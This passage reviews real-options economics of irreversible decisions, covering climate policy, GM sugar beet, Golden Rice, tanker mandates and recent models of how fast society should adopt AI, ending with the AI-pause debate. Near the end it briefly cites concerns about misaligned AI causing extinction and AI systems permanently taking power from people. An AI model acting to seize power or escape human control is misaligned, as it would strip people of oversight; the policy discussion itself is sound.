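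*Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016) covers both a critical level of damage and random events, and examines how strict the policy should be as well as when it should begin. Sims and Finnoff note that in earlier work the sunk cost often had more influence than the irreversible damage. In a seminar on the paper, Sims said that political inflexibility also makes policies hard to undo. Sims and Finnoff suggest that environmental disputes persist partly because people define precaution differently and disagree about how irreversible the damage is.

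Some recent climate models also include polluting equipment that owners cannot replace quickly. Uncertainty in these models can favour lower emissions and a higher carbon price, even though owners then write off more of that equipment early. The main reason is that higher temperatures make disasters more likely.

### How long a wait is worthwhile

Which irreversibility weighs more depends mainly on how long the damage lasts, how much of the policy's cost the government can recover, and how soon it will learn the true harm. It also depends on whether emissions affect the chance of a catastrophe and whether the government can correct a mistake later. We can compare all of these on one scale by varying the ten years that the government waits to learn the true harm in Pindyck's two-period example. The table gives the longest delay for which waiting is at least as good as adopting the policy now.

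| Case | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| Base case, with a decay rate of 2 per cent | 14.0 years |
| 90 per cent of the policy's cost recoverable | 4.6 years |
| Emissions add a small risk of catastrophe | 7.2 years |
| Decay rate of 1 per cent | 5.6 years |
| Decay rate of 1 per cent, with later removal possible | 9.3 years |
| Decay rate of 0.5 per cent | 2.9 years |

In the catastrophe case, each year's emissions add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year, a tenth of the ordinary damage from those emissions, yet the risk halves the longest time worth waiting.

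In the removal case, the government can take leftover tons out of the air for $450 each once it has learned whether the harm will rise. At a decay rate of 1 per cent, a ton does $400 of damage if the harm stays at today's level and $600 if it rises, so removal is worthwhile only if it rises. Even at that price, the option to remove tons adds almost four years to the longest worthwhile wait.

A research programme that will give an answer in ten years would justify waiting only in the base case. With a decay rate of 0.5 per cent, close to Pindyck's figure for greenhouse gases, the answer would have to come within three years.

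## Approving a new technology with irreversible benefits and costs

When a technology needs approval before anyone may use it, waiting keeps it off the market, whereas waiting to control pollution lets a harmful activity continue. Releasing the technology is then the irreversible act, and society loses the benefits it would have brought during the delay. The agricultural economist Justus Wesseler and several co-authors adapted Pindyck's continuous-time model to this problem, mainly for genetically modified crops.

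### The largest tolerable cost

A new crop may raise farmers' incomes for as long as they plant it. It may also pass its genes to wild relatives, and nobody can reverse this. But if the crop lets farmers spray less pesticide, it prevents some of the lasting harm to wildlife and human health. Let W be the reversible net benefits, I the irreversible costs and R the irreversible benefits, all as present values. R corresponds to Pindyck's sunk benefit.

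Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, call a cost or benefit irreversible if it continues after the action that caused it has stopped. They assume that W fluctuates at random, as θ does in Pindyck's model, and that I and R are known. Adopting Pindyck's policy was worth bθ − K, and releasing the crop is worth W − (I − R). W therefore takes the place of bθ, and I − R takes the place of K. By the same algebra, the government should release the crop only if

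W > [γ/(γ − 1)] × (I − R).

In practice nobody knows I. Demont and colleagues therefore rearrange the rule to find the largest irreversible cost at which release is still worthwhile:

I* = W(γ − 1)/γ + R.

Suppose γ is 2, W is 100 and R is 30. Then I* is 80, whereas an ordinary NPV test would accept an irreversible cost of up to 130. I* is lower because W might fall after the release, so only half of W counts, while R counts in full.

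### Do irreversible benefits deserve extra weight?

In a later chapter, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens illustrate the effect of R with a farmer considering a switch to a new sugar beet. He would need a planting machine, at an unrecoverable net cost of €1,600. The new beet will earn him an extra €300 or €100 a year forever, with equal odds, and he will learn which after a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, investing now is worth €400 and waiting is worth €636. If he also receives a single payment of €500 for planting the beet, investing now is worth €900 and waiting €864, so he should invest at once. The payment is an irreversible benefit because he keeps it even if he later gives up the beet.

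However, a guaranteed €50 a year for as long as he grows the beet would have the same effect. It is also worth €500 in total and also makes the two values €900 and €864. The extra benefit changes the decision because it is certain, and it need not be permanent. Permanence would matter only if bad news could make the farmer stop planting, and in this example even the low income is positive. The same is true of the release rule, because a W that follows Pindyck's random process never falls below zero.

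*The Santaniello theorem of irreversible benefits* (Wesseler 2009) considers reversible benefits that may turn negative. The theorem states that irreversible benefits justify releasing a crop immediately even in this case, and even if an analysis that treated everything as reversible would reject the crop. This claim is too general, because the irreversible benefits must also be large enough. In the invented example, cutting the irreversible benefit R from 30 to 1 lowers the tolerable cost from 80 to 51.

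Biologists and economists may also disagree about which effects are irreversible. Insects that become resistant to a crop's built-in toxin may lose their resistance once farmers stop planting it, so some biologists regard resistance as reversible. Demont and colleagues give an example in which resistance disappears after three years but leaves an unrecoverable cost of €1,600. In this example, adopting the crop immediately is worth €60, while waiting a year is worth €171. The example shows that a reversible biological change can have an irreversible cost, but Demont and colleagues assume the size of that cost.

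### Sugar beet in the European Union

In 1998 the European Union in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops. In a study published in 2004, Demont and colleagues asked whether this was right for sugar beet that can survive a broad-spectrum weedkiller, such as glyphosate. Farmers who grow it can replace a mixture of herbicides with one product that breaks down quickly in the soil. The main worry was that the beet's pollen would spread this tolerance to wild and weedy beets. They analysed the decision as it would have looked in 1995, a year before American farmers began to plant such crops commercially.

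The economists estimated W with a model of the sugar market that covered fourteen European regions and five growing seasons. They assumed that farmers would eventually plant the new beet on 75 per cent of beet land, and that it would spread half as fast as herbicide-tolerant soybeans had in the United States. The EU fixed its sugar prices, so all of the gain in the model goes to farmers rather than consumers. The estimate leaves out the seed companies' profits.

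To estimate R, they valued each kilogram of avoided pesticide at €0.69, the lowest of three published estimates of its cost to health and wildlife, and added the value of the carbon dioxide saved by driving the sprayer less often. They calculated the hurdle factor from yearly margins in beet growing between 1973 and 1995. The table shows the yearly amounts per hectare of modified beet, and also the tolerable cost divided among all households.

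| Decision-maker | W | R | Hurdle factor | Tolerable cost per hectare | Tolerable cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €179 | €1.05 | 1.25 | €145 | €1.09 |
| Finland | €251 | €0.74 | 3.69 | €69 | €0.46 |
| EU, average of national hurdle factors | €199 | €1.59 | 1.67 | €121 | €0.69 |
| EU, treated as one region | €199 | €1.59 | 1.04 | €192 | €1.10 |

Finland would gain more per hectare than France but should tolerate less than half as much harm, because its margins fluctuated more. Good years in one country offset bad years in another, so a single decision-maker for the whole EU faces less uncertainty and can tolerate more harm. Demont and colleagues consider it more realistic to average the national factors than to treat the EU as a single decision-maker. Using that average, the tolerable cost is €103 million a year, compared with €169 million in annual farm benefits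 forgone under the moratorium.

The 2002 paper concludes that the moratorium was right if households valued the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more. Demont and colleagues doubted that people would accept the perceived loss of biodiversity for less than that, and cited evidence that shoppers will pay to avoid modified food. But shoppers may pay partly because they dislike eating the food, which labelling could address, and partly because they worry about wild plants.

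In their later chapter, they use the same figures to suggest the opposite. The tolerable cost of €121 per hectare is 76 times R, and they find it hard to believe that the environmental harm could exceed the environmental benefit by so much. This comparison is weak because R measures avoided spraying, while much of the feared harm comes from gene flow, which could be large even if R is small. The irreversible benefit also hardly affects the result, since removing it would only lower the tolerable cost from €121 to about €119.

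### What the sugar-beet rule leaves uncertain

In the sugar-beet model, a government that waits learns only how profitable the crop will be, and nothing about gene flow, because the model fixes I from the start. The political scientist Meira Hanson notes in *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens* that their examples deal mainly with uncertain benefits, while much of the public debate is about harms that nobody has yet thought of. If people can discover those harms only by growing the crop widely, a moratorium will not reveal them. Uncertain farm profits may still justify the hurdle factor, but they were hardly the public's reason for wanting to wait.

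Hanson also questions whether irreversible benefits cancel irreversible costs one for one. Such cancelling is plausible for a farmer's subsidy and planting machine, but less so for human health and the loss of a wild plant. Under the tolerable-cost rule, nobody has to put a price on the ecological harm during the calculation, but somebody must still compare that harm with a sum of money at the end.

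The hurdle factor depends heavily on how the analyst expects W to move. The sugar-beet study assumes that each change in W lasts until the next one. But W may instead revert to its mean, so that a good or bad year soon gives way to a normal one, which makes waiting to see next year's profits less useful. Wesseler (2002), in *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops*, compared the two assumptions for French rapeseed, using revenue data from 1970 to 1995. The benefits had to reach 2.43 times the net irreversible cost if changes lasted and 1.30 times under mean reversion.

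Wesseler put the actual benefits at 1.32 times the cost, so the two assumptions lead to opposite decisions. Because the cost was itself an assumed figure, this result is weak evidence about whether France should have approved the rapeseed. It does show that the decision can depend on which assumption is chosen, and statistical tests often cannot determine which is right. If the same two factors applied to sugar beet, the tolerable cost per hectare would be about €84 or €155.

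### The delay of Golden Rice

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) model a government that learns about the feared harm from Golden Rice. The rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. They assume that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. When they wrote, no country had approved it.

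They use low estimates of how well the rice would work and value each year of healthy life at $500. After subtracting the costs of publicity and plant breeding, they put the value of introducing the rice in 2002 at $2.764 billion. A ten-year delay lowers that value by about $707 million and means losing about 1.4 million years of healthy life, discounted at 3 per cent a year, or 2.0 million without discounting.

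About three-quarters of the health benefits are irreversible because they come from preventing deaths and permanent eye damage. The calculation gives them no more weight than the other benefits. This is correct because the harm that a delay allows is an irrecoverable loss, like the deaths in Sunstein's air-pollution example.

Wesseler and Zilberman then ask how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Let N be the value of the rice without the feared harm, G the feared harm, q the probability that the fear will prove unfounded, h the yearly chance of finding out, and r the discount rate. Releasing the rice now is worth N − G. Waiting is worth qNh/(r + h), because the government will release the rice only if the fear proves unfounded. The government should therefore wait if G is greater than

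G* = N × [r + (1 − q)h]/(r + h).

If q is one half and the expected wait is ten years, G* is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year when spread over ten years. In this model, $199 million a year is the smallest feared cost that would explain the delay. Readers can easily mistake it for the yearly cost of the delay itself.

Neither q nor h is based on evidence about what Indian officials believed. G* would be about $0.84 billion if q were 0.9 and about $2.55 billion if q were 0.1. The formula also includes the whole of G as a cost of releasing the rice now, although the government thinks the harm may not exist. Unless G already means the expected harm, it should be multiplied by 1 − q, which would double the threshold to $3.4 billion.

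### Can a delay reveal what a government fears?

We can infer fear from the delay only if the rice was ready and the government was free to approve it. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that officials may have had other motives, such as re-election or side payments, and include these among the "perceived costs". A minister could delay the rice to win an election without believing that it would harm anyone. The $199 million therefore combines fears about the crop with political motives for delaying it, and does not measure either separately.

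Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that the date came from what experienced breeders had expected, and that regulation then slowed the breeding. Developers had to take one genetic change through approval and cross it into local varieties instead of trying several in parallel. This may account for part of the delay, but the estimated cost still depends heavily on the date. If the rice could not have been ready before 2007, the delay up to 2012 would have cost about $330 million instead of $707 million.

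The reply also states that regulation has cost billions of dollars. The 2014 paper's cautious estimate for ten years in India is much lower, though its formula gives about $4.8 billion under the optimistic assumptions about the rice. Other critics argued that cheaper remedies for vitamin A deficiency were available. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite those remedies.

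The 2014 model also implies that opponents gain most by raising doubts shortly before a decision. If an answer is expected in two years instead of ten, the government loses less by waiting, and G* falls from $1.7 billion to about $1.46 billion. But in the model, the chance of an answer is the same every year, so a government that has waited ten years without one still expects to wait another ten. If opponents can keep raising new doubts, the answer may never come, and an analyst who keeps h at 0.1 will overstate the value of waiting. In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017) modelled the perceived risk as a random process that becomes less uncertain during the delay, and applied the model to three African crops.

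### When the mandate is the sunk act

A government can also commit itself by requiring a technology. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, the United States passed a law in 1990 that required new tankers to have two hulls, one inside the other. Owners had to convert or retire older ships by 2015. Dikos and Sgouridis, in *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry*, apply Pindyck's model to this law. They treat its entire cost, about $9 billion, as sunk, and argue that the law also discouraged work on designs that might have been safer or cheaper. According to evidence the US Coast Guard cited, double hulls worked best in low-energy accidents, but a rival "mid-deck" design worked best in high-energy ones.

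Treating the whole cost as sunk is an exaggeration, because Congress could repeal the law and avoid the extra cost of every tanker not yet built.

In the paper's simplest calculation, each ton of spilled oil does between $35,771 and $68,400 of damage a year, and the government should impose the mandate at once. But the paper also describes these figures as the cost of each ton spilled, which suggests that the damage should count only once. The calculation counts it every year until the oil decays, which makes the benefits about 19 times as large. If the damage counts once, the same figures make imposing the mandate now worth about $1.6 billion and waiting five years to learn the true damage worth about $2.0 billion.

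Dikos and Sgouridis then change Pindyck's model to allow for rare, very large spills. Without such spills, the benefits of the mandate had to be 2.6 to 10.2 times its cost, depending on how much oil was already in the sea. With them, the required ratio was about 2.2. The model assumes that the mandated double hulls would end all spills, so a higher chance of very large ones strengthens the case for acting early. However, experts estimated that double hulls would have reduced the *Exxon Valdez* spill by only 40 to 60 per cent.

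A mandate's wording also affects how much it commits a government. The international rules on double hulls allow equivalent designs. The American law lets the Coast Guard reconsider alternatives, but the agency had accepted none, so owners who wanted to trade with the United States had to build double hulls. A limit on how much oil a tanker may lose in an accident would have let shipbuilders change the design as they learned more.

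## Models of AI adoption when harm may be permanent

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. Economists have since built several models of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might do permanent harm. These models resemble those for crops and pollution, but their conclusions depend heavily on how people learn about the harm. In the Golden Rice model, the government had the same chance of getting an answer every year, whether or not anyone grew the rice, but people may discover some of AI's harms only by using it.

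### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology proves disastrous, as it may, every sector using it begins to suffer damage, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop students using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

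Let μ be the chance that a disaster will ever come, given that none has come yet. If one is coming, it strikes with a probability of λ in any year. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe, so μ falls, by Bayes's rule, at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, so μ falls to 19.2 per cent after one quiet year and to 8.4 per cent after twenty.

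The planner decides for each sector separately. Let Q_O and Q_N be the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and r the discount rate. After a disaster, a sector using the new technology suffers yearly damage of m times Q_N, and has a chance η of being unable to switch back. If m is at least 1 and the technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should use it only if

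Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (m − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)].

The left side is this year's extra output. On the right, μλη is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and the sector is stuck. A stuck sector loses the amount in brackets, which is the old technology's future output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

In the example, r is 4 per cent, g_O is 2 per cent and η is one half. If g_N is 2.6 per cent and thirty years have passed without a disaster, the new technology produces 19.7 per cent more than the old one. For a sector with m = 2, the expected loss is 17.9 per cent of the old technology's output, so the sector should switch. For a sector with m = 3, the expected loss is 29.2 per cent, so the sector should wait.

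Acemoglu and Lensman spread m evenly between 1 and 5. The table applies their formula at two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance of a disaster | Share of sectors using it, 2.6 per cent growth | Share of sectors using it, 3.8 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
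| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. At the lower rate, no sector should use the technology for the first 18 years, although it is more productive almost from the start.

### Why adoption starts slowly and then speeds up

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk. It is also convex, meaning it accelerates, even though μ falls by less in each later decade. Expected damage is μ times the size of the damage, so when μ halves, sectors with roughly twice the potential damage can adopt. At the lower growth rate, the highest acceptable m is 1.1 after twenty years, 2.2 after thirty and 4.1 after forty.

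This shape depends on how the sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show in an appendix to the working paper that if all sectors risk the same damage but the technology is more useful in some than in others, learning tends to make adoption slow over time instead.

More surprisingly, the model implies that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. Damage is proportional to Q_N, so a better technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of total value, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. But the size of this effect depends heavily on the chosen numbers. With growth of 3.8 per cent and a discount rate of 4 per cent, the present value of permanent damage is 500 times its first-year amount, compared with 71 times when growth is 2.6 per cent. If the damage is fixed instead of growing with the technology, the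 result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption. The result also reverses for sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

All of the delay comes from irreversibility. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, all sectors should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. If one user in ten were unable to switch back, instead of half, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 22 years instead of 43.

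Although Acemoglu and Lensman describe gradual adoption as a way for society to learn before it commits, the planner in their model only compares this year's gain with this year's risk. She doesn't need to consider what she will know next year, because any sector can switch back freely until disaster strikes. Waiting is valuable because a sector that hasn't adopted the technology isn't locked into it when the disaster happens.

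The model also lets people become more confident that a technology is safe while nobody uses it. In the slower-growth case, μ falls from 20 to 9 per cent over the first eighteen years with no users. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave for later work the case where early use speeds up learning or adds to the risk. A related problem is that λ stays the same as the technology improves, so ten quiet years with weak systems count as much as ten with powerful ones, although the powerful ones could do more damage.

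The inputs are also rough. The starting probability of disaster is set at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser disasters. The exact dates matter less than the direction of the results, which depends on the assumptions about damage.

### When firms decide

A private firm will adopt too early if it bears only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a firm in a sector with m = 3 acts as if m were only 1.73, the square root of 3. After thirty years the firm expects to lose 14.9 per cent of the old output and gain 19.7 per cent, so it switches when the planner would wait. A tax of about 14 per cent of the old output would make up the difference.

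The government can tax every sector at the same rate, adjusted over time, if the sectors that do the most damage are also those whose firms bear the most damage themselves, as in this illustration. But a single rate cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so it is not enough when that order is wrong. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. The government can then do better by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox", though the term more often means a supervised trial with a few users.

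### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks what changes if people can discover harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, each unit of use brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so if a tenth of the economy uses it, the chance is one in ten.

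Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first (β = 0.9). A society that will never learn anything more about the risk should use AI if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25 per cent.

If society can stop using AI after the first period, using it everywhere reveals the truth. This is worth b − μd at first and β(1 − μ)b later, because society carries on only if AI proves safe. The total is positive if

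μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb),

or 39 per cent in this example. (Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs imply a plus.) With a 35 per cent chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.40 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second. It should adopt AI because of what it will learn, even though AI looks like a bad bet.

If use is permanent, everyone who starts in the first period also bears any harm in the second. Society should then adopt AI everywhere only if the chance of harm is below 15 per cent. Between 15 and 29 per cent, it should adopt AI in part of the economy and expand later if no harm appears. The best starting share is 69 per cent of the economy when the chance of harm is 20 per cent, and 42 per cent when it is 28 per cent. Above 29 per cent, any early use has a negative expected value, although the draft puts the upper limit for partial adoption at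 33 per cent.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which the evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses AI, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table gives the highest chance of harm at which society should use any AI in the first period. In the middle row, a laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the harm if it exists.

| How society learns | Use can be reversed | Use is permanent |
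|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 25% | 25% |
| From a laboratory | 25% | 19% |
| From use | 39% | 29%, with full use only below 15% |

The journal Economic Policy states in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the article it published, that learning from real-world use turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay. This is right only when use can be reversed. A society that puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would adopt AI everywhere if it expected to learn nothing, but if it expects to learn and use is permanent, it should start with less.

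The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratories can test things that work the same way outside them, such as medicines and building materials. Laboratories are less useful when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A short trial might show that AI makes school assessment harder, but not how students would study after several years with it. These slow changes in behaviour may also be among the hardest to reverse, so it may be impossible to adopt AI early and then withdraw it in the cases where people would learn the most from doing so.

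Gans deals with harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and does not try to model a catastrophe. In his model, the damage has a fixed size and stops when people stop using the AI. If a catastrophe itself revealed the harm, the information would come too late to help.

### Testing on a limited number of users

In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Yet in the reversible version of his model, a small experiment is never the best choice. The chance of finding harm rises only in proportion to use, so society should adopt AI everywhere or not at all.

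In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer can release an algorithm to n households in the first period, and then to everyone or no one in the second. The test produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees a result. Because α is less than 1, small tests are more informative than they would be if this probability were proportional to n. If α is one half, a test on a quarter of κ households produces a result half the time.

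When the algorithm's expected harm exceeds its benefit, the best number of testers is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the number of households. Λ is the expected later gain per household from having the information, divided by the expected loss per tester today. Suppose that κ is 10 per cent of households, α is one half and Λ is 0.1. The test should then include 2.5 per cent of households. A developer for whom Λ is 0.15 would choose 5.6 per cent. Developers do overestimate Λ in the model, because they are more optimistic than the rest of society and ignore most of the harm to other people.

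Under the formula, some testing is always optimal, partly because the test has no fixed cost. In this model, unlike Pindyck's, greater uncertainty always means more expected harm, because harm is the square of a random number whose average is zero. This is one reason Guerreiro and colleagues find that greater uncertainty calls for testing before release.

### Taxes, liability or approval

In this model, a developer who is liable for all the harm will make the same choices as the planner if everybody agrees about the risk. But suppose an algorithm is worth 100 to each user, and the regulator expects it to do 120 of harm while the developer expects 60. The developer will release it, expecting to pay only 60. Liability is weaker still if the developer cannot pay more than it has earned from sales.

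A tax fixed in advance can prevent this release, but it cannot reliably produce a test of the right size. Two developers who pay the same tax will choose different numbers of testers if they expect different results, and the regulator cannot see what they expect. If the tax depended on their stated beliefs, an optimist could pay less by pretending to be a pessimist.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a cap on the size of the test, followed by approval or withdrawal. The regulator can set the cap without knowing the developer's beliefs. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes avoid the problem because firms in their model agree with the planner about the chance of a disaster. Gans is more favourable to liability in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). In his model of two competing technologies, liability outperforms restrictions imposed beforehand in many cases.

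The argument for approval relies on Guerreiro and colleagues' choice to calculate welfare from the regulator's beliefs about the risk. In their model, a developer who disagrees with the regulator is therefore always too optimistic rather than better informed. They acknowledge that liability looks better when developers know much more than regulators, and that large firms may influence the regulator.

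They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of a developer limiting deployment to learn about the risks. The example shows that a firm may limit a release without being legally required to, but not that it will choose the size a regulator would want.

In the main model, the developer can withdraw the algorithm after the first period, and it then does no further harm. Guerreiro and colleagues treat permanent release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then allows a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This now-or-never rule removes the options of testing and waiting as well as withdrawal.

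A more natural version would keep the second period but not let the testers give up the algorithm. Under the paper's formula for information, a small enough test would still be worthwhile, because the first few testers reveal so much. That would no longer be true if the test could make the release permanent for everyone, for instance if someone copied and published the algorithm.

### A pilot as a third choice for a firm

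*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) applies real-options theory to a firm that can deploy an AI system now, wait, or pay for a pilot. The firm's income from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. Deployment has a sunk cost, and a system installed today captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing, but it increases the firm's skill before the firm decides whether to deploy.

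In Tewari's example, the quality of AI is 1 today, the firm's skill is 0.8 and deployment costs 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill to 1.2. The table gives the value of each choice.

| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of the improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

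Faster expected progress can make a firm less willing to deploy AI today, because the system it installs will soon be out of date. To prefer deployment to a pilot, the firm must be able to capture about 48 per cent of the improvement if it expects a quality of 1.8, and 73 per cent if it expects 2.4. Greater uncertainty about progress does not change the value of deploying now, but it makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, since the firm can still decide not to deploy if AI turns out worse than expected.

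A pilot is better than waiting only if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. A demonstration that works with only one AI company's current model may teach the firm running it nothing it can use later. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, describes the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

Much of this does not apply to a society. The firm can lose at most 0.12 on a pilot, and nobody else is harmed. The firm learns from its pilot how to use AI, not whether AI is dangerous, so the result does not directly support testing as a safety measure.

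The firm can also rely on AI improving while it waits, because other firms keep buying and developing it. If a whole society waited, developers would have less income and fewer users to learn from, and AI might improve more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman model an entire economy but still assume that the new technology grows at the same rate even before any sector uses it.

Tewari allows for competition by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of waiting or piloting. This amount represents lost customers, data rights or influence over technical standards, some of which a firm may never regain. But rivals gain much of what the firm loses, so society may lose much less.

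### Other recent models

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models permanent harm that can occur without a sudden disaster. In the model, people who rely on AI explore less on their own, and beyond some level of use their ability to deal with unfamiliar problems can collapse. Private users value this ability less than society does, so they use too much AI, although moderate use can benefit everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that competing developers deploy too soon when each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe.

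*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares building transformative AI, which would greatly speed up economic growth, with never building it. In one case, a planner should build the AI only if the chance that it is misaligned from the start and causes human extinction is at most about 0.28 per cent. In other cases, the future with AI has infinite value, so she should accept any risk short of certainty. These limits assume that she must build now or never. Letting her wait could lower the limits but not raise them, since it would give her another alternative to building today.

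Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), who find that changing a sandbox's limits over time works well when the regulator does not know how firms learn.

### What the models assume about delay

| Model | What is uncertain | What cannot be undone | How people learn | Best policy | Irreversible cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster will come | Use in some sectors after a disaster | From time without a disaster | Adopt slowly, starting with the safest sectors | None |
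| Gans | Whether AI is harmful | Either nothing or all use | From use or a laboratory | Use AI early if it is reversible, and more cautiously if not | None |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | How much harm AI does | Nothing in the main model | From a limited test | Cap the test, then approve or withdraw | None |
| Tewari | How fast AI improves | The cost of deployment | By observing progress, with skill from a pilot | Pilot first if the skill will last | A fixed sum in an extension |
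| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Whether AI is misaligned | Extinction | They don't | Build only if the risk is low enough | Not modelled, as there is no option to wait |

In the first three models, a society that delays AI loses its benefits in the meantime. These losses could include lives that AI would have saved, which cannot be recovered and are counted in full. But the society can always adopt AI later, on terms at least as good as today's. Because only deployment is treated as irreversible, making it harder to reverse can only strengthen the case for caution. The models therefore cannot be used to test whether irreversible effects of delay would outweigh those of deployment.

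Suppose that, in Gans's model with laboratory learning, use is permanent, the chance of harm is 20 per cent and the other numbers are as before. Adopting AI everywhere immediately is worth 0.38 and waiting for laboratory results is worth 0.45, so society should wait. But a delay meant to be temporary may turn out to be impossible to end, and the chance of this is the lock-in probability. If society gets nothing from AI when this happens, a lock-in probability above about 16 per cent makes immediate adoption the better choice. With a 24 per cent chance of harm, the lock-in probability would have to be above 79 per cent.

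## What cannot be undone in AI deployment and in AI delay

In most of the AI adoption models, a society that waits can always adopt AI later. Many people who want to pause AI development rely on the same premise. They argue that a society that is unsure should pause, because it can end a pause that proves unnecessary but cannot undo a catastrophe.

### The asymmetry argument and the reply

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also doubts that a society that stopped developing AI would leave it stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares someone who opposes a pause for fear that it will never end to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case he can never get warm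 again.

In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks developers not to build AI that rapidly improves itself, because if people lose control of it, they may never regain control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, unemployment and misuse that AI might cause, but they see a "greater and more irreversible risk" in AI systems that could permanently take power away from people.

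The usual reply is that delay has permanent effects too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

Others doubt that a pause would be easy to end or harmless while it lasted. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment. If a pause broke that momentum, progress would depend only on slow improvements in computer chips. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. Max Hodak answered that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin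 (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*.

These replies describe different kinds of permanence. Deaths during a pause cannot be reversed, but they do not prevent anyone from ending the pause, whereas a loss of investment might.

### Which effects close options

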